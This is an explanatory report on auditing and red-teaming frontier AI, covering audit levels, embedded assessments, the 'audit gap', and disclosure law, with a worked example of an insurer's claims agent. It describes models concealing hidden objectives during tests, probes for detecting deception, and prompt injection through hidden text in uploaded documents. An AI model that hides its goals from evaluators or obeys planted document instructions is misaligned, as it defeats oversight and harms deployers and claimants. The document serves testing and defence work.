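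AAL-1 reflects the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for developers of the most capable models. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon, which would give auditors more non-public information and a broader view of the company. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

Most outside assessments fall well short of a full security assessment. Brundage and colleagues found that these assessments rely on public information and publicly available products, which rarely reveal under what exact conditions a developer ran its tests or whether it withheld bad results. They want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. An audit should also state when its conclusions expire,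 because a change to the model or its surrounding software can make them misleading within days or weeks.

In July, the level of an audit would have affected what it examined. An audit of a single OpenAI model's properties could have been accurate without ever covering the package store. Auditors examining the whole company would have had more reason to ask what all the test agents shared, though nobody can know whether they would have found the flaw. The proposal is largely untested, and many of its contributors work for organisations that carry out or promote outside assessment. This is a reason to want evidence from trials, which Brundage and colleagues also call for at the two highest levels.

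Embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside a company with employee-like access, are a more immediate way to reach some of the neglected layers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that these evaluators examine at least three areas: how the company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what permissions and restrictions those agents have, and whether the company's models behave as intended throughout their development. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks red-teaming part of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

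This choice of subjects looks sensible because monitoring and restrictions on agents were the layers that failed at OpenAI. Under the proposal, assessment would be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the company's board or a similar body. This arrangement would have given evaluators a chance to hear about the message boards in May, instead of arriving after the attack.

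An evaluator at a developer's office might not have noticed the fault at Irregular, because it was on a supplier's network. The recommended minimum also omits the protection of model weights, although the proposal suggests adding this later. A company that announces an embedded assessment may therefore still have left several layers of its security unexamined.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* calls for testing that starts much earlier. It distinguishes "micro-level" red teaming of the model from "macro-level" red teaming of the whole system over seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At the inception stage, the retailer's red team would ask whether a chatbot should issue refunds at all. At the design stage, it would look at how customers might game the chatbot, and whether staff could monitor and overrule it. These questions are easy to ask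 before anyone writes code. A red team that receives the finished chatbot can only report that the refund tool was a bad idea.

The drawback is that almost any question about a product now counts as red teaming. The retailer still needs to know who will answer each question and what evidence they will accept. Otherwise, "system-level red teaming" could be as vague as "not comprehensive".

### The audit gap

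*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that even excellent red teaming cannot support some of the claims that laws and policies now expect developers to substantiate. It focuses mainly on claims of absence, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objective. A model that conceals such an objective during tests will give answers that look the same as those of a model that never had one.

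They call the resulting mismatch the "audit gap". For each law or policy, they estimate the level of access that its accepted evidence assumes (*A*) and the level that independent verifiers can usually get (*V*). The scale runs from prompting the model, through reading documents, to grey-box, white-box and deeper access. A gap exists whenever *V* is lower than *A*. They rate a gap amber if secure access arrangements could close it, and red if closing it would take access that nobody provides at scale.

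Seth and Sankarapu applied this to 21 laws, policies and other frameworks. Among the seven they discuss in detail, they rated California's SB-53 red. Singapore's AI Verify did best, because ordinary tests can check many of its claims. They call a claim "fragile", though it may still be true, if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support it.

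The central argument is sound for a model that conceals its objective perfectly. In the terms of Kaur's calculation, a clean result would have a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should change nobody's mind. But concealment may be imperfect. Suppose a model with a hidden objective gives itself away in one test out of 1,000. It would have only about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 independent tests undetected, so a clean result would be good evidence against that kind of model. The argument holds again if the model can recognise tests and gives itself away only in real use. How much behavioural tests can establish therefore depends on how well models conceal their objectives, which is partly an empirical question.

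Looking inside the model may help detect deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes caught 95–99% of deceptive replies and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. But if only ten replies in 10,000 were deceptive, they would flag nearly all ten along with about a hundred honest ones. A flag would therefore be a reason to investigate, not proof of deception. The experiments also used scenarios that researchers had constructed, so the probes might be less accurate on kinds of deception that nobody anticipated.

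Seth and Sankarapu recognise that this evidence could be fragile too, and call this the strongest objection to their proposal. A probe might respond to something that merely accompanies deception, or a developer might train a model to satisfy the probe. Alongside using probes, they therefore propose altering parts of the model's internal activity to see which ones produce a behaviour, and comparing the model before and after safety training. Agreement among all three kinds of evidence would be more convincing than any one result.

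Seth and Sankarapu's proposed trial does not quite address the problem they began with. It covers claims that a verifier can check on a set of prepared cases. Their example is the claim that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. Evidence from inside the model could strengthen such a claim, but it would not show that the model has no hidden objective. Current secure computing environments also cannot support the full trial for the largest models, though Seth and Sankarapu think parts of it could work now on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (individual weights).

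The ratings also call for caution. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts and used secondary sources for the rest. A company may be able to comply with a law by documenting its own procedures, even if nobody can verify the underlying claim, so whether the law "assumes" deeper access is partly a matter of interpretation, as they acknowledge. Their estimate of *V* comes from voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025 and excludes one-off arrangements, so it does not reflect the embedded assessments of 2026.

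One objection, which matters particularly to deployers, is that developers can design controls that limit the damage even if a model has bad intentions. Seth and Sankarapu reply that many laws are about the model itself, which such controls don't address. That may be true, but the retailer mostly cares about the damage. If the refund tool rejects anything over £100 and a person approves every tenth refund to the same account, the retailer can limit its losses without knowing whether the model has bad intentions. It still needs to test that these limits hold, since OpenAI mistakenly believed that its agents were isolated.

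The audit gap also measures only how deeply verifiers can examine a model. Complete access to Claude's weights would not have revealed the internet connection on Irregular's network. A law could require white-box testing, and a developer could comply, without anyone examining the suppliers or the people who answer alerts.

### The case for narrow tests

Narrow tests are still useful because they can answer a clear question quickly. On 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts to find out whether Claude had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had identified all three incidents by the next day. A review of the company's entire security would have taken far longer, and the faulty tests might have kept running in the meantime.

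Narrow tests can also go deeper for the same money. If the retailer can afford ten days of specialist work and spreads it over ten layers, each gets one day, which may be enough to read the refund tool's settings but not to develop a difficult attack on the model. Covering even one incident thoroughly is expensive. Wijk and colleagues estimate that in six days they used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, to answer seven questions.

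A partial test is also easier to repeat. If the retailer rewrites the chatbot's refund instructions, it can send the same 1,000 prepared requests that evening and compare the results with the previous ones. It could not repeat a full assessment after every change. Developers face similar time pressure before a release. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation involving thousands of simulations, which is long enough to compare a new model's hacking ability with an older one's but not to inspect a developer's whole organisation.

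Testing behaviour is also the right way to answer many questions. Seth and Sankarapu accept that ordinary tests are often adequate to support claims about bias or robustness against specified problems, and to show that a model has a particular ability. To find out whether the chatbot gives worse service to customers who write in poor English, the retailer should send matched messages and compare the replies; access to the weights would add little.

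A sensible order is to look briefly at every layer first, then spend most of the budget where a failure would do the most damage. For the retailer, that might mean a morning on each layer, then a week on the order database and the tools that can reach it. The first pass would find few subtle flaws, but it could catch an obvious one, such as a database with no password, before the retailer spent the whole budget on jailbreaks.

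Someone also has to check where one test ends and another begins. After the July incidents, Anthropic said it would examine its vendors more rigorously, and OpenAI included isolation, monitoring and stop conditions in its planned review of outside testing. Irregular plans to document each exercise's setup and assumptions with its customers, which should make it easier to notice when a model has been told in its prompt that it is offline but the network is still connected.

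## How deployers should read a disclosed limit

A deployer rarely sees the records in which a tester and a developer agree how a test will work. More often it has only a few sentences in a system card, such as this invented example:

> Over two weeks, an outside firm held 400 adversarial conversations in English with the model through its API. It found no critical issues. This work was not comprehensive.

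Suppose a home insurer reads this while deciding whether to build a claims agent on the model. The agent would read the receipts, repair estimates and letters that claimants upload, and could pay claims of up to £2,000 without human approval. The insurer handles 200,000 claims a year.

### What the insurer can conclude

If the disclosure is accurate, people who were trying to make the model misbehave held 400 conversations with it and saw nothing they considered critical. A critical failure rate of, say, 5% in English conversations like theirs is therefore very unlikely. The insurer has some reason to keep considering the model.

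How much a deployer can conclude from a report of no critical problems depends on what the firm means by "critical". If its testers reserve the word for help with weapons or major cyberattacks, they could have seen the model reveal one customer's address to another and rated the problem medium. The firm could have found dozens of these leaks and still truthfully reported no critical problems.

The conversations provide almost no evidence about the documents and payments that make the insurer's agent risky. A dishonest claimant could add a line of white text to a repair estimate, telling the agent that a manager has already approved the claim. The disclosure doesn't mention uploaded files or tools, so the model could probably do nothing worse in the test than write something it shouldn't have.

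The insurer therefore needs to run several tests itself:

- Plant instructions in every kind of file the agent accepts, including scans and photographs, and see whether it follows them.
- Ask the payment tool directly for £2,001, for a second payment on the same claim, and for a payment to someone other than the policyholder. The tool should reject all three, whatever the model requests.
- Pose as one claimant and try to get another's details out of the agent.
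- Repeat these attacks in the other languages that customers use.
- Submit honest but awkward claims, such as a blurred receipt or two estimates that disagree, because the agent can pay the wrong amount without anyone attacking it.
- Send a burst of suspicious claims without warning the claims staff, with the money going to a test account, and time how long they take to stop the payments.

The developer could not have done most of this on any budget, because the payment tool, the claims and the staff belong to the insurer. For the insurer, every test a developer commissions is non-comprehensive, whether or not the system card includes that term.

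### Why the 0.75% limit does not apply to claims

By the 3/*n* rule, 400 independent conversations without a critical failure put the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 0.75%. This limit holds only for critical failures in more conversations of the kind the firm held. A deployer that processes 200,000 claims a year can't use it to budget for at most 1,500 wrongful payments, or £3 million, because claims differ from those conversations and a wrongful payment is a different kind of failure.

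The real figure could be much lower or much higher. If one claimant in 500 plants an instruction and it works 30% of the time, the insurer makes 120 wrongful payments a year, or 0.06% of claims. If a wording that works half the time spreads online and 3% of claimants use it, the insurer makes 3,000, or 1.5%, which is twice the supposed upper limit. These percentages are invented too. The real figure depends on how many claimants attack and how often attacks through documents succeed, and the firm measured neither.

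Even for English conversations, 0.75% may be too low. Suppose the firm tried each of 20 attack ideas in 20 conversations. If results from conversations using the same idea were about as similar as in the earlier AdvBench example (ρ = 0.1), the 400 conversations would provide as much information as 138 independent ones, and the limit would be about 2.2%.

The insurer can use the 3/*n* rule on its own data. It could give the agent 3,000 randomly chosen past claims, with payments switched off, and compare its decisions with the correct ones. If the agent approved no wrongful payments, the upper limit would be 0.1%, or 200 claims a year. However, past claimants wrote their documents for human readers, so hardly any of those documents would contain instructions for an AI.

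Attacks need a separate test. If none of 300 planted documents succeeded, the upper limit on the success rate for attacks of that kind would be 1%. If one in every 500 claimants is an attacker, that limit allows up to four wrongful payments a year. The number could be higher if someone devises a more effective attack than the insurer's testers did.

### Ten things to ask about a test

Ahmad and colleagues list what a developer might disclose about a red-teaming exercise, but the insurer needs somewhat more. Their list covers which versions testers used and when, the categories of testing, the testers' backgrounds, and examples that influenced decisions.

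| Ask about | In the invented disclosure | What the insurer should find out |
|---|---|---|
| Version | "The model" | Whether the firm tested the release on sale or an earlier checkpoint |
| Configuration | Not stated | Which safeguards, tools and reasoning settings were on |
| Layers | The model, perhaps with its safeguards | Whether anyone attacked it through uploaded files or connected tools |
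| Threats | "Adversarial" | Whether the firm played fraudsters, or only people seeking dangerous information |
| Access | An API | Whether the firm could see the chain of thought, or what had blocked an attack |
| Time | Two weeks | How many people worked on it, and whether the model changed meanwhile |
| Independence | "An outside firm" | Who chose and paid the firm, and who could change its report |
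| Findings and repairs | No critical issues | What the firm found below "critical", what the developer repaired and who retested it |
| Exclusions | "Not comprehensive" | Which tests the firm considered and left out, and why |
| Changes since | Not stated | What the developer has altered since the test |

The insurer should ask about version and configuration first, because a bad answer to that question can make the other answers irrelevant. For example, if it plans to reach the model through a service that lacks one of the developer's safeguards, it needs results from tests without that safeguard. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026), an essay on how system cards turn test results into public claims, notes that Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives prompt-injection results both with and without safeguards, so a deployer can use whichever set matches its product.

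Deployers who ask which threats the firm tested should also ask how it attacked. Samadi cites a Google DeepMind report on instructions hidden in documents and web pages, which found that testing with attacks that do not adapt to the defence can produce false confidence. Deployers can't tell from the number of conversations whether the attacks adapted. One person could have held all 400 in ten working days, spending about 12 minutes on each, or a program could have sent 400 prepared openings in an afternoon.

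Two weeks is also only half the EU Code's 20 business days, though that matters less to the insurer than to someone worried about biological weapons.

Summary labels can hide details a deployer needs. Samadi's main example is OpenAI's rating of GPT-4o as a "medium" risk for persuasion. The model's text only marginally crossed the threshold for medium, and its voice was low risk. A company planning a telephone service could wrongly conclude that the voice was medium risk if it read only the overall label.

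For each question, the insurer may find that the test matches its planned use, that it doesn't, or that nobody will say whether it does. If the test matches, the insurer can rely on the result within the test's limits. Otherwise it should treat the matter as untested and either run a test itself or change the product so that the answer matters less. For example, if the insurer cannot find out how the model handles hidden instructions before launch, it could have a person approve every payment above £200.

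A large developer may not reply to a small deployer at all, so the deployer should start with the questions whose answers would change its plans. For the insurer, those are the questions about layers, version and later changes. It can answer the question about layers itself by uploading doctored repair estimates.

### The cost of punishing candour

Suppose two developers commission the same test. Developer A writes in its system card that the testers did not try instructions hidden in documents. Developer B writes only that outside experts tested its model extensively. An insurer choosing between the two models takes A's sentence as a sign of a weak model and buys from B.

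The insurer has mistakenly treated A's disclosed limit as evidence about the model, when the limit only describes the test. It has also mistaken B's silence for evidence that B covered the subject.

If enough buyers do this, A loses business for disclosing a limit they needed to know about. Its staff will notice, and next year's system card will describe the testing as extensive instead of stating the limit. Penalising honest statements of scope also gives developers another reason to be wary of scrutiny. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* acknowledges that they may already worry about outside assessors uncovering improprieties that damage their reputation or expose them to legal action.

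The insurer should be slightly more suspicious of B because B doesn't say whether it tested its model against hidden instructions. B would have had every reason to report a good result, so its silence makes it more likely that it either skipped the test or did badly. But B may have withheld the result for security reasons or assumed that readers would not care, and the insurer can ask B which it was.

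Deployers can avoid both mistakes by asking every developer the same questions and recording "not stated" as "not tested". A and B then receive the same mark for hidden instructions, and A is not penalised for its candour.

A disclosed limit can still count against a developer. If A sells its model specifically for processing documents, has had a year to test it and has never tried a hidden instruction, the insurer should think less of A's testing. It should also think less of B's testing for the same gap. The fault is the missing test, so the insurer should not rate A below B for mentioning it.

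Some stated limits are standard wording meant to protect the company from liability rather than candid disclosures. To recognize them, the insurer can check whether the sentence would be just as true in another company's report. "No test can identify every risk" would be true in any report, so it provides no information about this one. "The firm did not test uploaded files because its interface accepted only text" describes a particular test, so the insurer can see what the firm left out and why, and knows how to respond.

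A lawyer may insist on standard wording even in a report that is otherwise very specific, so such wording alone is not a bad sign. A long list of specific limits can also be unhelpful if the important one appears far down. The insurer can ask the testers which omission they would fix first with another week.

### What developers must disclose by law

The law fills few of the insurer's gaps, because most of the relevant rules apply only to a small number of very large developers and mainly concern catastrophes. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A trick that gets £2,000 out of a claims agent falls far below that threshold.

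The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Instrument | Status | Main duty or pledge on testing | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary and already in use | Companies that sign have qualified independent evaluators test their models | Mainly regulators |
| California SB 53 | In force | Publish a safety framework, and summarise catastrophic-risk assessments with each new model | The public; only the state for incidents and internal use |
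| California SB 813 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | None for developers, because audits remain voluntary | The state, which receives reports on verifiers' methods |
| California AB 1405 | Registry due by 1 December 2027; unregistered auditors barred from 2029 | Auditors state what they could not assess | The company under audit |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports | The public and the state |
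| Illinois SB 315 | Ban on false statements from 1 January 2027; audits and transparency reports from 1 January 2028 | An annual independent audit of compliance with the Act | A redacted summary for the public; the full report for the state |
| White House accord | Voluntary, since September 2026 | Work with an outside auditor or evaluator | No enforceable duty to tell anyone |

Of these state laws, only SB 53 already requires testing disclosures. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. When such a company releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It can include these in a system card. The statute does not explicitly require details of access,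 testing time or exclusions, so a disclosure like the invented one would probably meet the requirement on outside evaluators.

Developers must also list the languages that the model supports. The insurer would learn from this list that it can use the model in Polish, but not whether anyone tested it against attacks in Polish.

SB 53 gives developers a legal reason to be accurate. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. When they redact a published document, they must describe what they removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the full version for five years.

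Other information goes only to the state. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the public cannot obtain these reports under the state's public records law. From 2027, the office will publish anonymised totals each year. The insurer might therefore learn that several incidents occurred without finding out that one involved its own model.

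Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's public reports with the EU's AI Act, which requires disclosures directly to regulators. But Article 53 of the Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them documentation of the models' capabilities and limitations. An insurer in the EU that builds its own agent could ask for this documentation, but should not expect it to cover the agent's payment tool.

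California's two audit laws do not require anyone to undergo an audit. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which says that nobody has to undergo an audit to develop or use an AI system in the state. The law creates a voluntary status for expert auditors, called independent verification organisations. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant but does not decide the case. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's sponsor, also describes the framework as voluntary.

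AB 1405 bars auditors from auditing their own work or negotiating for a job with the company during the audit, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Their reports must describe any matters within the scope that they did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence, information, systems or access available to them. This is a good standard for a specific limitation, and the insurer could apply it to reports that the law doesn't cover. The law probably doesn't cover the invented test, because AB 1405 concerns audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The auditor also sends its report to the company under audit, and this law doesn't require the company to show it to customers.

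California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) brought several deadlines forward. The state must now publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 instead of the start of 2028, and open the register of auditors by 1 December 2027 instead of the start of 2029.

Illinois will be the first state to make audits compulsory. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) explains that SB 315 will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditor will check whether the developer complies with the Act. A developer could pass by following its safety framework exactly, even if nobody had tested the model on an insurance claim. New York's RAISE Act requires similar frameworks and reports but no annual audit, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

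The insurer could not enforce the White House accord if a company that signed it dropped its outside auditor. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes the executives who went to Washington as endorsing a federal vision that favours self-regulation.

Recommendations that California Governor Gavin Newsom released on 18 November would go further, making independent testing compulsory and letting state officials order the shutdown of a dangerous model. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the experts who wrote them also want the state to consider assigning auditors to companies. These are only proposals, and legislators could not introduce bills based on them until 7 December.

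### Terms to put in a contract

Since the law gives customers so little, the insurer has to get the rest by contract. It may need one contract with the developer and another with any firm it hires to attack its own agent.

From the developer, it should ask for:

- the testers' exclusions and any findings that bear on documents or tools, in confidence if necessary;
- notice before the model or its safeguards change, and the option to keep the old version while it tests the new one;
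- prompt notice of serious flaws and of their repair;
- permission to attack its own agent.

Permission matters because a developer's terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection. Longpre and Appel warn in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that broad readings of such terms deter people from looking for flaws. Without an exemption, the insurer could break its contract by sending the agent 300 doctored estimates.

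The contract with the testing firm should cover the possibility that the test itself was faulty. A 2026 commentary in SC Media, prompted by incidents such as those on Irregular's misconfigured network, proposes three terms. First, the firm keeps a dated record of every run, including the software version, the actual network access, the targets, and the configuration of the model and its safeguards. Second, the firm tells the customer if it later finds a serious fault in anything the customer's runs used, even if someone else's test revealed the fault. Third, the customer can ask the firm to check past runs against the faulty configuration and report which ones the fault affected.

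The third term could matter a great deal to someone relying on a clean result. Suppose the firm discovers three months later that a connection error cut off 150 of the 400 conversations, and that its software recorded each of them as "no critical issue". Only 250 conversations remain, so the upper limit rises from 0.75% to 1.2%. If the firm kept no record of which runs failed, nobody can make this correction.

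The insurer did not commission the 400 conversations, so it has no contract with the firm that ran them. It would need the developer to promise to pass on any such notice. The proposal does not include that promise, but the insurer has the same need for notice.

Testing firms could object that they find small bugs constantly and would spend their time writing to old customers. The commentary addresses this by limiting the duty to material faults in a configuration or shared service that the customer's own runs used. A harder problem is that firms delete old logs, and the team running a test may not know what the team maintaining the software has changed. The commentary argues that a contractual right would push firms to keep better records before they need them. This is plausible, but it is only one commentator's proposal. The insurer should at least agree with the firm how long it will keep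 the records, since a right to check old runs is useless once the logs are deleted.

### Reporting flaws after release

Some failures will appear only once claimants start using the agent. If it pays a fraudulent claim because of hidden text in a repair estimate, the insurer should block the trick and tell the developer, whose other customers may have the same problem.

Longpre and Appel, who summarise a proposal by 34 co-authors, recommend a standard flaw report. It would identify the system and time, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, name the policy it violates and include tags to help the developer set priorities. If the flaw is in the model's output, the report should also include how often that output appears for relevant prompts. For example, a report that the agent obeyed hidden text in 11 of 50 test estimates is much more useful to a developer than one alarming screenshot.

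They also want developers to promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules for testing, and to accept reports of flaws beyond security. Many companies offer only an email address for reports, and those with bug bounties often restrict them to security flaws. A report that an insurer's claims agent systematically underpays people who write poor English would not qualify for such a bounty, although the insurer would want to know.

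A flaw in one model often exists in similar ones, so Longpre and Appel propose a central body that would pass each report to every affected company. Shared flaws also make early disclosure risky. If the insurer published the hidden text on the day it found it, criminals could try it on other insurers before anyone had a fix. The central body could instead warn the affected companies privately if it knew who they were. Identifying them is difficult because companies often don't say publicly which model they build on.

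### When to test again

The insurer should decide in advance what will trigger a new test, and match the size of the test to the change:

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The developer releases a new version or changes its safeguards | The past claims and all the planted documents |
| The insurer rewrites the agent's instructions | The past claims and a sample of the planted documents |
| The insurer raises the payment limit or connects another tool | Direct tests of every tool and its limits |
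| The agent starts accepting a new language or type of file | Attacks in that language or file type |
| Someone reports a flaw in this model or a similar one | The reported attack, with new wordings |
| A tester finds a fault in an earlier test | Every run that the fault affected |
| Staff notice an unusual pattern of payments | An investigation first, then tests based on what it finds |

The insurer can't rely on published reports to learn when the model changes. SB 53 requires a new transparency report when a developer substantially modifies a model, but large developers set out in their own frameworks how they decide what is substantial. An update could fall below a developer's threshold and still change how the agent treats hidden text.

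*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that outside assessors carry out targeted investigations after serious incidents or material changes at a developer. Few deployers could afford to hire outsiders that often, but the insurer can keep its planted documents and run them again overnight whenever something changes. It should add new attacks regularly, since a model may learn to recognise the old ones. Until the results are in, a staff member can approve the payments.
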